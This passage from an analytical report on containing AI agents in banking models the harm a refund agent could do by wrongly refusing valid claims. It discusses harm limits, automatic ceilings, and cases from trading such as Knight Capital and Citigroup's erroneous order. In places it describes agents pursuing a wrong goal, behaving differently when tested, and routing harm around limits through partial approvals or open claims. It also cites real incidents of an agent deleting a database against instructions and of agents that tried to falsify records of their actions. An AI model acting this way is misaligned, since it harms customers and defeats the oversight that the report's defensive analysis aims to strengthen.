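| Longest wait the bank will accept | Claims staff must decide each day | People needed, roughly |
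|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 238 |
| 1 day | 8,000 | 190 |
| 2 days | 6,000 | 143 |
| 4 days | 2,000 | 48 |

The bank's present staff could therefore keep every wait to four days or less. To promise a maximum wait of one day, the bank would need about 140 more people who knew how to decide refunds and had other work on a normal day. Few banks would pay for that, since they probably bought the agent to reduce staffing.

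The staff also have to stay in practice. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of a global survey, lists "collective forgetting" among the key risks, meaning that people forget how to step in by hand. If out-of-practice staff took twenty minutes over each claim, 48 of them would decide only 1,000 a day. Taking turns at the random checks on refusals would slow their loss of skill, though 60 checks a day is only enough work for one or two people.

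Another approach is to make waiting less harmful. After the 2022 cyber stress test, Breeden and Mackinnon told firms to consider how much their fallback systems could handle, and to prepare measures such as emergency cash or larger overdrafts for customers whose payments didn't arrive. The refund bank could increase the overdrafts of people in the queue. It could also pay the 8,000 claims a day that staff can't reach. About 1,600 of those would be invalid, which would cost the bank £320,000 a day, and more once fraudsters found out.

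Banks may also decide differently. In a sector exercise described in Data Protection Report's *Bank of England cyber resilience exercise* (2019), participants varied significantly in their willingness to suspend services over integrity problems. If several banks used the same refund model, some would switch it off and others would keep it running. If they all switched it off in the same week, they would compete for the same temporary staff. More generally, defensive actions that protect individual institutions can together amplify disruption across many, according to the Dubai Financial Services Authority paper.

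### Switching the agent back on

The Dubai paper, written with the Cambridge Digital Innovation and Regulation Initiative, sets a higher standard for recovery than getting a service running again. Its goal is "trusted recovery", which means restoring critical operations with confidence in identities, systems, data and transaction records. The paper is neither policy nor guidance, so it places no duty on firms, even in Dubai.

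It also treats completing unfinished work and reconciling outcomes as part of recovery. At the refund bank, a sudden stop would leave some claims partly processed. The agent might have approved a refund without sending the payment, or sent the payment without recording it. Restarting those claims from the beginning would pay some customers twice, so staff would first have to match each claim against its decision, payment and letter.

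Checking that the records match wouldn't find the wrong refusals, though, because a refused claim, a refusal letter and the absence of a payment are consistent with each other. Confidence in the records is therefore not enough reason to restart the agent. The paper's discussion of authority comes closer to the problem, because it covers whether a firm controls the outcomes it intends as well as the actions it permits.

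After an outage, a bank knows that the service has recovered when it returns correct replies again. To know that the refund agent has been corrected, the bank has to test its decisions. If the agent approved all 600 old claims in a test set that staff knew to be valid, the bank could be 95% confident that it wrongly refuses fewer than 0.5% of such claims. Staff would need about 100 hours to prepare those claims, and the backlog would keep growing during that time unless they had prepared them in advance.

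## How harm could be measured instead of downtime

A bank could add a harm limit to the time limit in its impact tolerance. This would be the most damage the bank will let a service cause before the service must be stopped, measured in money, people affected or wrong decisions. To set it, the bank would have to decide how many wrong refusals are too many, which the Consumer Duty leaves open.

### The formula

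For a service that makes errors at a steady rate:

harm = actions per day × share that are wrong × loss per wrong action × (detection time + containment time)

The refund agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong. Each error costs a customer £200, so customers lose £20,000 a day. With a harm limit of £100,000, the bank has five days from the first wrong refusal to stop the agent. Stopping it takes six hours, which leaves four days and 18 hours to notice the errors, compared with 90 days in the original example.

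Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, proposed something similar for AI systems that are "continuously available and continuously wrong". Firms would extend their impact tolerances to cover correctness and decide in advance when a deteriorating model counts as failed. Shelby doesn't give a figure for this threshold. A correctness threshold also wouldn't limit how long the service may stay below it, whereas a harm limit accounts for both the error rate and how long the errors last.

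The five days apply only to an agent that gets 1% of its decisions wrong, and the bank won't know the error rate in advance.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Harm per day | Time until harm reaches £100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £2,000 | 50 days |
| 1% | £20,000 | 5 days |
| 10% | £200,000 | 12 hours |
| 40% (half of all valid claims) | £800,000 | 3 hours |

Fortunately, frequent errors are also easier to find. With an error rate of p, the 3/p random checks that give a 95% chance of finding an error take 3/(p × n) days if staff check n decisions a day. The harm by then is

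10,000 × p × £200 × 3/(p × n) = £6 million / n

A higher error rate does harm faster but is also found sooner, so checking 60 decisions a day keeps the harm before the first discovery to about £100,000, whether the agent gets 0.1% or 10% of decisions wrong. Sixty checks is a minimum, because one error doesn't prove that the agent has changed, and the calculation leaves out the harm done while the bank stops the agent. If the agent refuses half of all valid claims, it does £200,000 of harm in the six hours the bank takes to stop it, twice the limit, even if staff notice at once.

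*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by their consequences, does this calculation with probabilities. It multiplies the chances that a firm detects a failure (d), responds in time (t) and contains it (c). The share of harm remaining is 1 − dtc. With chances of 90%, 80% and 90%, about 35% of the harm remains. If the response always comes too late, detection prevents no harm. The calculation assumes that the firm is equally likely to detect harmful and harmless failures. If reviewers mostly notice harmless ones, such as spelling mistakes in letters, more harm will remain than the formula predicts.

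### Losses that differ, grow or last

The payments agent from the discussion of detection makes one £200,000 error every ten days on average. That also comes to £20,000 a day, so the formula gives the same five days. Over those five days, there is a 61% chance of no error and a 39% chance that the bank exceeds its limit by at least £100,000. For this agent, the bank needs a limit on the largest single loss as well as on the total.

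Accuracy does not measure how much damage an AI system does when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes two file management agents that are both right 80% of the time but whose failures do very different amounts of damage. It therefore scores the severity of harm separately from whether an agent follows rules. It uses a language model to judge severity, because the possible harms are too varied to score with fixed rules. A bank using this method would also have to check the model's judgements.

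Errors can also become more frequent over time. The table assumes £200 per error and a limit of £100,000.

| Wrong refusals | When harm reaches the limit | Harm on the following day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 every day | End of day 5 | £20,000 |
| 1 on the first day, then one more each day | Day 32 | £6,600 |
| 1 on the first day, then twice as many each day | Day 9 | £102,400 |

If the total harm doubles each day, the bank has nine days, but being one day late doubles the total. Harm could grow this way if agents pass a bad rule to one another.

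Suppose the bank repays everyone when it discovers the problem, and that waiting again costs each customer £1 a day. Each customer gets the £200 back, but together they have still lost £405,000 after 90 days. If the bank counted only this permanent loss, it would not reach its limit until day 45. Counting the full £200 until the customer has the money is stricter and simpler, and it doesn't let the bank subtract repayments it may never make.

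*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, largely by how reversible they are. Drafting a letter is fully reversible, closing a case is partly reversible, notifying a customer is hard to reverse and moving funds is irreversible. The refund agent does all four, so the bank could set a separate limit for each, fairly high for closed cases and close to zero for large payments.

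Two Federal Reserve economists go further. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the formula banks use for expected losses on loans:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is how much an agent's action can affect. There is a proof that when harm is irreversible, detection can't keep the worst losses within a limit and only prevention can. But the proof assumes that nobody can intercept the action, and this already assumes most of the conclusion. A bank that holds large payments for an hour before releasing them has time to stop a wrong one.

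Nagaraj and Lee's argument about shared models is more of a problem for harm limits. If ten banks use the same model and each has a limit of £100,000, customers could lose £1 million in the same week without any bank exceeding its limit. A regulator worried about the total would have to set a limit for the sector or, as Nagaraj and Lee recommend, restrict how many banks rely on one model.

Harm that isn't financial should be counted separately. The refund bank could add a limit of 500 affected customers, and another of 5% of valid claims for any one group of customers. The agent would stop at whichever limit it reached first. Separate limits avoid the need to put a price on a missed medical appointment. For serious harm to people, though, the limit may be so low that the agent would pass it before anyone detected the problem. In the simulated clinic, teams of agents built on Opus 5 mishandled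 29.5% of urgent cases. At that rate, a clinic with ten urgent patients a day would mishandle about three on the first day.

### Dangerous failures that nobody has noticed

Engineers who design safety equipment have measured this sort of hidden danger for decades. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. The standard defines a failure as dangerous if it leaves the system unable to act when needed. It separates dangerous failures that the system detects by itself from those that stay hidden until someone tests the system.

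Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ and engineers test the system at intervals of T. On average a failure happens halfway between two tests, so it stays hidden for T/2. For a system with one channel, meaning no duplicate parts, the average probability that it fails when needed is roughly

λ × T/2

With one hidden failure every ten years and a test every year, the probability that the valve stays open in an emergency is 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05, or one in twenty. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) places that in the lowest of four safety integrity levels. If the equipment detected those failures itself and engineers repaired each within eight hours, the probability would be about 0.00009, because nearly all the risk comes from the time a failure goes undetected.

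The closest equivalent at the bank is the alarm that monitors the number of refusals. If a software change silently cuts off the alarm's data about once every ten years, and the bank tests the alarm once a year, there is a 5% chance that the alarm is not working when the agent goes wrong. Monthly tests would reduce that chance to about 0.4%.

The same reasoning applies to audits of the agent itself. If the bank audits refunds every 90 days and always finds the problem, wrong refusals will have lasted 45 days on average and cost £900,000. To be sure of keeping the cost within £100,000, it would have to audit at least about every four days.

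Tests also miss some faults. *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from HSE, the UK workplace safety regulator, describes a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year that engineers can test fully only every four years. Its average probability of failure is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which can find a little over half of the failures, reduces this to 0.015. Running the partial test every hour would reduce it only to 0.014, because the faults it can't find would remain. Similarly, a bank could run thousands of English-language test claims through its agent every night and still not know how it handles foreign-language receipts.

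The estimated risk reduction from a safety system can fall a lot when the calculation allows for faults that tests miss. In a worked example from The 61508 Association, it fell from a factor of 717 to a factor of 295.

### Why a wrong goal is not a random failure

The main objection to borrowing this formula is that it applies to equipment that breaks at random. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes the definitions in IEC 61508. A random hardware failure comes from wear and similar processes. Nobody can predict when one valve will fail, but the rate across many valves is fairly predictable. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a mistake in the specification or the software, and recurs until someone changes the design. According to the standard's notes, nobody can accurately quantify the rate of systematic failures.

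The refund agent's preference for low payouts is systematic. It came from training or an update, and every copy has it. A bank therefore has no reliable value of λ for calculating the chance that its agent will acquire a wrong goal.

IEC 61508 deals with systematic faults by regulating how engineers develop the system. Part 7 of the standard (IEC, 2010) lists techniques for avoiding systematic failures and techniques for controlling random ones in separate annexes. According to Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, a design that meets all the required measures earns a systematic capability rating from SC1 to SC4. The rating reflects how carefully the engineers worked rather than a measured failure rate. This approach would be hard to apply to AI agents because developers don't yet have training methods that reliably prevent wrong goals.

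Some engineers think the standard is wrong to leave systematic failures out of its calculations. According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the committee left them out because it assumed that engineers would fix each one permanently. exida argues that fixes often don't work and that these failures occur under conditions that seem random, so engineers should count them all. This is persuasive for an agent already in use, because claims with faded receipts arrive unpredictably and the bank can measure how often the agent wrongly refuses them. It is less persuasive for estimating the chance that the next model will have a wrong goal, because each new model differs from those the bank has records for.

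The objection weakens the harm limit much less than it weakens the calculation for valves. The harm formula needs no estimate of how often agents go wrong, because it assumes that one already has, just as the resilience rules assume that a disruption has already occurred. The objection does weaken the rule about half the test interval, which assumes that failures begin at random times and that a faulty part fails its test. A wrong goal may arrive with an update, in which case the bank should test straight after every update, and an agent that recognises the test may pass it.

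ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, is closer to the problem because it covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, a car's camera and software may work exactly as designed and still fail to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. The standard classifies this as a shortcoming in the design or its specification. Developers who follow it are expected to search for the conditions that trigger such behaviour, reduce the number of dangerous situations they don't yet know about, and show that the remaining risk meets a criterion set beforehand. For the refund agent, a developer would look for the kinds of claim it refuses too readily. However, the standard wasn't written for misaligned agents, which may behave differently when they are being tested, whereas low sun affects a car's camera whether or not the car is being tested.

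### Error budgets

Software engineers who run large online services already accept a set amount of failure. If they promise 99.9% availability over 30 days, their error budget is the other 0.1%, or about 43 minutes of downtime. While budget remains, they can release new features. When it runs out, they usually concentrate on reliability.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, extend this from availability to the quality of decisions:

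error budget = (1 − target) × number of decisions

The firm gives the agent less autonomy as its error budget runs down. With a target of 99.5% correct decisions, the refund agent could make 1,500 errors in 30 days. It would reach that number in 15 days, and the errors would cost customers £300,000. To keep the harm within a limit of £100,000, the bank would need a target of about 99.83%, which allows 500 errors in the same period.

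An error budget suits the ordinary mistakes that any service makes, but unlike a harm limit, it counts a wrong £5 refusal and a wrong £200,000 payment as one error each, and it refills every month. An agent that wrongly refused 499 claims a month would therefore cost customers £1.2 million a year without exhausting its budget. Telukunta and colleagues support their framework with three studies of public evidence on agent failures, tools and deployments. The studies show that firms govern agents poorly, but they don't show that cutting an agent's autonomy in this way reduces harm.

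Both methods depend on finding the errors. *CASEL* (2026) instead keeps a running total of the harm that the agent's unchecked actions are expected to cause, and blocks any action that would take the total over a budget. The bank would not have to wait for complaints. But expected harm is guaranteed to stay within the budget only if the estimate for each action is never too low. If the bank assumes that 1% of refusals are wrong, each refusal adds £2 to the total, and a £100,000 budget lasts almost 24 days. In fact, nearly 5% of the refund agent's refusals are wrong, so customers would have lost about £476,000 by then.

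Hsu, a former acting head of a US bank regulator, and colleagues propose pass-or-fail conditions, called floors, for each AI agent a financial firm uses. An agent that fails any floor can't get a reliability profile, however good its average performance. A limit on harm would work well as a floor. Their paper is still a working draft. The profiles also don't cover fairness, so a firm would have to check separately whether errors fell on one group.

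Guidance for engineers still tends to use time as the measure. At the fourth of five maturity levels in AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring*, a firm sets a recovery time objective for each way its agents can fail. That would help with an agent that crashes, but if an agent refuses valid claims, the firm would first have to decide what counts as recovery.

### A test in which nothing stops

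A harm limit is only a number until the bank tests whether it can keep to it. PwC's *Rising to the AI resilience challenge* (2026) recommends scenario tests for gradual drift and corruption, but it gives no measure for passing. The refund bank could run such a test as follows:

1. A small team picks a start date and keeps it secret from the staff who monitor refunds.
2. From that date, the team changes one in eighty approvals to a refusal in the records those staff see. The real customers get their money as usual.
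3. The team adds five invented complaints a day, since no real customer has anything to complain about.
4. It records when somebody recognises that the agent is acting wrongly, and when staff would have stopped it.
5. It multiplies the total time by £20,000 a day.

The bank passes if the result is below £100,000. It should repeat the test with errors that affect only foreign-language receipts, with errors that grow slowly, and with the alarm disabled. *R-BED* recommends including a monitoring failure because a bank can reduce its average losses and still have no protection in the worst case, when many simultaneous failures overwhelm the people who respond.

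The agent can't skew this test by behaving better when it suspects one, because the team changes the records and not the agent. But the team has to invent the errors, and a misaligned agent may make different ones.

If people approve the agent's decisions, the bank can also test how well they review them. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally giving reviewers a wrong proposal, recording how often they catch it, and blocking it before it takes effect. If reviewers turn out to approve proposals automatically, the agent should count as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

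### The Bank of England's 2027 test

The Bank of England will include frontier AI (the most capable models) in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the exercise will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore affected services. The article describes the plan as expanding the Bank's work on sophisticated cyber incidents.

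This sounds like a test in which the service stops and has to be restored. The refund bank would have nothing to restore, because every claim gets an answer. The Bank of England's other preparations also appear to focus on attackers. UK Finance, the banking trade body, reported that the Bank was considering AI scenarios for CBEST and STAR-FS, two schemes that test firms' defences against simulated attacks. This emphasis is understandable, since 88% of firms in the Bank and FCA's research expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

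The Bank could still design a scenario without an outage by reusing the altered payee details from its 2022 test. According to Breeden and Mackinnon, one aim of that test was to explore how quickly firms could identify the nature of the disruption. But the test began with a confirmed attack, so it couldn't show how long firms would have taken to notice one.

Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the Bank's work with other countries' authorities on AI trading agents will focus on herding, which could deepen a sell-off without any outage. That work wouldn't show whether a bank can notice its own agent treating customers wrongly.

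The 2027 exercise could test this without touching live systems. The Bank could give each firm 90 days of invented refund records, released one day at a time, with the agent's errors starting on a date that only the Bank knows. Each firm would say when it would raise the alarm and when it would stop the agent, and the Bank could then calculate how much customers would have lost.

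## How harm could be limited before anyone notices it

A limit on harm works only if someone is measuring the harm. A bank can also restrict in advance what an agent may do, so that losses stay below a set amount even if nobody knows that the agent is acting wrongly, or why. Brokers and stock exchanges have used such restrictions for years, because a trading program can lose large sums before anyone reads the first alert.

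### Limits that need no diagnosis

Even with a £500 ceiling on each payment, an agent that makes 10,000 payments a day can pay out £5 million a day. A ceiling also doesn't protect the refund agent's customers, who lose money when the bank doesn't pay, so that agent's limits have to apply to refusals.

| Limit | Example for the refund agent | What it bounds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on each action | It may refuse claims only up to £500 | The largest single loss | Many small losses add up |
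| Cumulative ceiling | After 2,200 refusals in a day, staff decide any further claims it would refuse | The day's total | Harm fits within the normal volume |
| Rate limit | It may refuse three claims a minute | How fast harm builds up | Slow, steady harm passes |
| Human approval above a threshold | Staff approve any refusal above £300 | Large errors | Staff approve without looking |
| Delay before an irreversible action | The bank holds refusal letters for two days | Harm that the bank can't undo | Nobody checks during the delay |
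| Automatic withdrawal of authority | It loses the power to refuse claims every five days unless staff have checked 62 recent refusals | How long it can run unchecked | Renewal becomes a formality |

The cumulative ceiling gives the firmest guarantee. If the agent began refusing every valid claim, a ceiling of 2,200 refusals a day, averaging £200 each, would limit the cost to customers to £440,000 a day, compared with £1.6 million without a ceiling. But the ceiling has to leave room for the 2,000 claims a day that the agent should refuse, and for busy days. The refund agent refuses 2,100 claims on a typical day, so it does not reach the ceiling.

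To guarantee that harm stays below £100,000, the bank would have to assume that every refusal might be wrong. It could then let the agent refuse only 500 claims before somebody checked them, and the agent would reach that limit in under six hours. Checking all 2,100 refusals a day would take about 50 people. Limits on volume therefore work well for containing an agent that goes badly wrong but poorly for one that goes slightly wrong.

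A rate limit does little to reduce harm from an agent that handles refunds, because customers decide how fast claims arrive. It helps more with an agent that can create its own work, such as a trading program stuck in a loop.

Delaying refusals does less harm than delaying payments, since most of the customers who wait aren't owed anything. If the bank pays approved claims at once but holds each refusal for two days, about 200 wrong refusals will still be on hold when somebody notices the problem. The bank can reverse those before the customers hear anything, but the other 8,800 wrong refusals will already have gone out.

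An agent normally keeps running until somebody decides to stop it. Under the automatic withdrawal rule in the table, it stops refusing claims unless somebody has done about ten hours of checking. That checking would probably reveal at least one wrong refusal. Customers will have lost about £100,000 by day five. The agent can still approve claims when it can no longer refuse them, so the backlog stays small.

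### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router ran for about 45 minutes without stopping and built up positions that cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the incident in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

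Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that made the function stop once an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so on the eighth server the setting switched on Power Peg again, without a working counter to stop it.

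Seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth received 212 customer orders and sent out millions of orders in response, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own.

The account where Knight's unexplained trades collected had a position limit of $2 million, but nothing happened automatically when the account exceeded it. If the positions built up at an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second.

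That left staff to notice the problem themselves. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw large positions building up when trading began, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

Staff then looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They misdiagnosed the fault and, in one attempted fix, removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. An automatic stop at $2 million wouldn't have needed a diagnosis. Knight already had automatic stops for some of one trading group's strategies, which shut those strategies down when losses passed a limit.

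The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already required such controls for brokers with direct access to exchanges. The controls must be designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit and capital thresholds for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The firm must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule for over a year before the incident and that its 2012 certification was defective.

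Knight lost its own money, so it had a strong reason to want a working limit, but it didn't have one. The refund bank has less reason to want one, since wrong refusals save it money until it has to pay redress. This is a fairly good argument for making limits on refusals compulsory.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London trading business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* to the firm, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

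A price feed was down that morning, so the system multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1. The field the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields showed the true total.

| Stage | What it stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks on individual orders that the trader couldn't override | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| A pop-up with 711 messages, and a final confirmation | Nothing more | $196 billion |
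| Missing data and closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | $24.6 billion |
| The trader's cancellation at 09:10 | The rest | $1.4 billion already sold |

The pop-up mixed the blocks with warnings that the trader could dismiss, and only the first 18 of its 711 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the warnings at once. One of them should have given the total value of the basket, but because of the missing prices it showed only that the system couldn't find the figure. The final confirmation did show a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The PRA concluded in its own *Final Notice* that traders could click through the pop-ups "with ease".

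The blocks that worked allowed each order in the basket to be worth up to $2 billion, so 349 orders could have totalled $698 billion without breaching that ceiling. Citigroup later cut the ceiling to $250 million, which would still allow the same number of orders to total about $87 billion. London lacked a cumulative ceiling that would cancel the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The FCA found that such a limit would have prevented the incident.

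Slow execution also limited the harm. The trading algorithm was meant to spread the sales over the rest of the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion worth after 14 minutes. Even these sales coincided with a fall of just over 4% in a broad index of European shares. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total.

The people monitoring the trades were little help. One team was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't pass on 284 alerts. Another team, whose system had filtered out most of the suspension alerts, sent its first email about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader found the error by looking at the desk's overall risk, which showed a negative position of $800 million instead of a positive one of about $1.1 billion.

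This was a human mistake, but it is informative about AI agents because a person approved the order several times. The limits that worked did not depend on anyone reading them.

### What trading law requires

The PRA fined Citigroup partly for breaching a UK rule on algorithmic trading. The rule requires firms to have suitable trading limits, prevent erroneous orders, and test and monitor the systems that do this. Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time but not an order's path through all of them. A bank could make the same mistake by testing its refund agent, payment software and complaints system only separately.

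The European Union's RTS 6, a 2017 regulation for firms that trade by algorithm, is more detailed. Before an order leaves the firm, software must check its price, value and volume, and the firm must limit how many messages it sends to an exchange. The firm may override a block on an order only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers verify the order and a designated person authorises it. At Citigroup, the trader who made the mistake could dismiss the warnings without anyone else's approval.

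RTS 6 also requires a kill function, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. This shortens the containment time but not the detection time, since someone has to decide to use it. It also doesn't reverse completed trades, so Knight could have stopped its router with such a function and would still have owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares. At the refund bank, the equivalent would cancel refusals that customers hadn't yet received, which is another reason to hold the letters for two days.

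A less well-known provision fits AI agents better. It requires a firm to count how many times a trading strategy has run. After a set number of runs, the system must shut itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. This works even if nobody suspects a problem. The five-day rule for the refund agent applies the same idea, but also requires someone to check some decisions before turning the agent back on.

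These trading rules are relatively easy to automate because an order has a price and a size, which software can compare with a limit in a fraction of a second. When an AI system refuses a customer money, software can read the amount but can't tell whether the customer was entitled to it. Ceilings on amounts are therefore easy to copy from trading, but checks for erroneous decisions are much harder.

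### Stopping a whole market

Limits inside each firm don't cover harm that builds up across firms. Stock markets have circuit breakers for this. In the United States, if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. (The shorter pauses don't apply late in the afternoon.)

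Circuit breakers respond to price moves whatever the cause, so nobody has to diagnose the problem first, but they miss any harm that doesn't move the index. The fall on the morning of Citigroup's error was too small to trigger the American rule. Knight's purchases and sales were nearly equal in value, so much of their effect on an index would probably have cancelled out, even though 37 individual stocks moved by more than 10%. Refund agents at ten banks could refuse valid claims for months without affecting any market price.

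A halt can also cause the panic it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. On 7 January the market hit the first threshold, reopened after 15 minutes and almost immediately hit the second, apparently because investors rushed to sell while they still could. Trading ended within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the system that evening.

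The thresholds may have been the problem, since they were only two percentage points apart. American trading halted at the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020, and the market did not fall far enough to trigger the 13% halt on any of them. This suggests that a circuit breaker with well-spaced thresholds can calm a market. But AI agents could learn where the thresholds are and sell ahead of them faster than people can, so the evidence from 2020 may not apply to markets where they trade.

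### Proposals for AI agents

Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England raised the idea of market-wide limits for AI in a speech at a European Central Bank conference on 30 June. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) described the Bank's concern that similar agents could make price swings larger, especially if their objectives drifted from the original goals. She sees the question as now also being whether the financial system can "observe and contain" what models do, not only whether firms can use them well.

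Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, like circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Breeden did not propose any, and the Bank's simulations of herding were still under way. Breeden also said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, so there is some time to find out whether guardrails are needed.

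A kill switch for AI trading would be harder to build than a circuit breaker. An exchange sees orders but not the models behind them, so it would need firms to label orders that came from agents and probably name the model each agent ran on. With those labels, it could stop agents built on one faulty model and let everyone else trade. But stopping those agents might remove many buyers at once, and prices could then fall further.

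Breeden doubted that a person could approve everything agents do, and called for regulators to keep asking whether existing rules are sufficient. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has put more weight on human approval. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation published in June, lists steps that firms can take with agents, including:

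- defining actions that are prohibited or need a person's approval
- requiring one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value
- keeping agents from using payment systems directly, so that a person carries out the payment
- giving agents only the permissions they need
- a kill switch, which can shut the agent down completely or move work back to people in stages

This covers most of the limits in the table at the start of the section, but without figures. The transaction controls also apply only to money that moves, so they don't cover the refund agent's refusals. The FSB's closest measure for refusals is a right for customers to appeal against an AI system's decisions, such as a refused loan, but this helps only customers who suspect that the decision was wrong.

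The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and to oversee riskier uses more intensively. The FSB also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". Dropping the suggestion was sensible, because a manager who thinks of the refund agent as a diligent employee will probably check it less.

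None of this binds firms. The FSB described its draft as a menu of practices rather than an international standard. GFMA (2026), a trade association for global financial markets, asked for the guidance to remain based on principles and opposed making its practices and case studies prescriptive. Firms differ too much for one numerical limit to suit them all, but a regulator could require each bank to choose and automatically enforce its own ceiling on refusals, much as American brokers set their own capital thresholds.

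### When approval becomes routine

Human approval above a threshold is probably the limit most likely to become less effective over time, even though it sounds the safest. About 95% of the refund agent's refusals are correct, so a reviewer who approves all of them without reading will be right 95% of the time and finish early. Careful reviewers take longer, so they look worse on any measure of productivity.

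The FSB draft tells firms to investigate when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, and to reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions. The first measure is easy to apply, but a high approval rate does little by itself to show careless review, because a reviewer should approve nearly everything a good agent recommends. A stronger safeguard is to hide the agent's answer until the reviewer has decided the claim. This takes the full ten minutes per claim, so a bank would have time to do it only for refusals of large claims or a sample of the rest.

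An agent can also stay under a threshold by splitting a large action into smaller ones. If payments above £500 need approval, it can still send someone £1,200 without approval in three payments of £400. A cumulative limit on payments to the same person over a week would catch this.

### What limits cost

Every limit that stops bad actions will sometimes stop good ones. How much disruption this causes depends on what happens when the limit is reached. Suppose natural variation in the number of bad claims gives a correct agent's daily refusals a standard deviation of 108. The agent will pass the ceiling of 2,200 on about 12 days a year, by around 40 claims each time. Staff can decide those claims in seven hours, so the ceiling creates very little extra work for the bank. If passing the ceiling shut down the whole service instead, thousands of customers would have to wait because of around 40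 claims.

False alarms are more expensive in trading. Citigroup's trader was selling shares to offset the risk from a client's trade, and a firm that can't complete such a sale is exposed to price movements until it can. Traders therefore have good reason to want loose limits. In March 2020, when markets were volatile, Citigroup raised the price move at which one control suspended trading in a share from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the change until after the incident two years later. The FCA found that the old setting would have reduced the amount sold.

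A bank could loosen its limit on refusals in the same way, perhaps during a wave of fraudulent claims, and forget to tighten it again. Making temporary changes expire automatically would help.

### Harm through another channel

A limit can't prevent harm from actions it doesn't cover. Citigroup blocked orders above 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, but only if they went directly to the market. The mistaken basket went through the trading algorithm, so the block didn't apply. If the basket had gone directly to the market, the block would have cancelled every order in it.

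An AI agent with the wrong aim may shift the harm to actions the bank has not limited. If the bank caps refusals, an agent that favours low payouts can ask customers for another document and leave their claims open. It can also approve £20 of a £200 claim, which the bank's software would record as an approval. The number of refusals would fall, and managers might think the agent had improved.

The bank can close both of these routes by limiting the outcome instead of the action. It could count every claim that the agent hasn't paid in full within three days, whether the agent refused it, reduced it or left it open. The ceiling would have to be somewhat higher, because some customers do need to send another document. This ceiling would also cover ways of not paying that nobody at the bank had thought of, but not other harms, such as revealing a customer's details in a letter.

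Narrow permissions help limit harm. For example, a bank's refund agent needs to read claims and record decisions, but it doesn't need to write software, browse the internet or see the accounts of customers who haven't made a claim. Each permission the bank removes leaves one fewer channel through which the agent could cause harm.

The limits also have to be in software that the agent can't change. An instruction in its prompt isn't enough, since Replit's coding agent deleted a database after its user told it not to alter anything. The count of unpaid claims also has to be kept in software the agent can't change, because some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for ways to falsify records of their actions.
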